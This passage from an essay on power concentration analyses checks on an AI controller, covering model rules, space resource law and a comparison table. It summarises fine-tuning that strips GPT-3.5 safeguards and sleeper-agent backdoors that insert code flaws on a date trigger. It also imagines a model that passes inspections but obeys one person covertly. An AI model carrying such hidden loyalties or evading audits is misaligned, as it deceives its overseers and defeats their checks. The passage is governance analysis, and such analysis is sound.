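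The developer can also remove the rules. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples through the company's public service, for less than 20 cents. Someone who owns the model can change it far more. Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's general-use models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution.

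Outsiders would have trouble detecting a hidden change to an AI model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model could similarly pass every inspection but follow one person's orders when it recognised her.

Davidson and his co-authors want companies to publish the rules their models follow, let outside auditors inspect the training, and require several people to approve any change. These measures help only while the auditors and approvers are independent of the controller. Making the rules impossible to alter would solve that problem, but then nobody could correct rules that turned out to be mistaken.

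### Law on space resources

A maximizer who wants the energy and matter of the solar system faces few legal obstacles. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, bars states from claiming territory in space and requires them to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. States must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there. But the treaty doesn't specify how to share the benefits or set up a court to enforce its rules, and a state can leave on a year's notice.

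Since 2015 American law has let citizens own and sell the resources they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, though not the bodies themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. The comparison works less well for a company that takes an entire asteroid apart, because nothing is left for anyone else. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have shared the benefits of mining fairly among states, but fewer than 20 countries ratified it. The United States, Russia and China did not, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024.

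Government licences are the most practical restraint. Rockets have to launch from some country's territory, and an American company needs its government's permission to launch from anywhere. That leverage would shrink once factories in space could build what they needed without supplies from Earth. The 2020 terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, already had customers agree that no government on Earth had authority over activities on Mars. The clause probably has no legal force, since a private contract can't cancel a treaty, but whoever supplied a Mars colony's air would have more influence there than a court on Earth.

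### The checks compared

A controller could remove some of these checks whenever she liked, while others are beyond her control. Only some of them protect the resources people live on. The rest protect a procedure, such as a vote, an audit or a licence, which she could follow and still leave the city without heat.

| Check | Could a controller remove it? | Living standards or procedure? |
|---|---|---|
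| Elections and a free press | Yes, if she controls the security forces, the count or the media | Living standards, through taxes and public spending |
| Unions and strikes | Automation removes most of their power without any further step | Living standards |
| Local permits and grid approvals | She can move, generate her own power or win over officials | Mostly procedure, though they can keep power available for homes |
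| Co-founders and shareholders | Yes, with enough votes | Procedure, and the owners' own money |
| Constitutional rights to necessities | Only by changing the constitution or defying the courts | Living standards |
| Soldiers and officials who refuse orders | Yes, by replacing them with machines | Neither directly, but they can bring her down |
| Foreign chip suppliers | Only after building a replacement industry | Neither directly |
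| Windfall clause | Not alone, if outsiders can enforce the contract, but no leading company is known to have signed one | Living standards, if the money goes to them |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Not without facing two attorneys general | Charitable purposes, which need not include necessities |
| Public benefit corporation | Yes, with a majority of votes | Procedure |
| White House accord | She can ignore it | Procedure |
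| Public dividend | Only through the legislature or the governor | Living standards |
| Utility's duty to serve | Only through a regulator or the legislature | Living standards |
| Rules inside AI models | Yes, if she controls the training | Procedure, mainly against illegal seizures of power |
| Space treaties and licences | Not while she launches from Earth, unless she wins over her government | Procedure |
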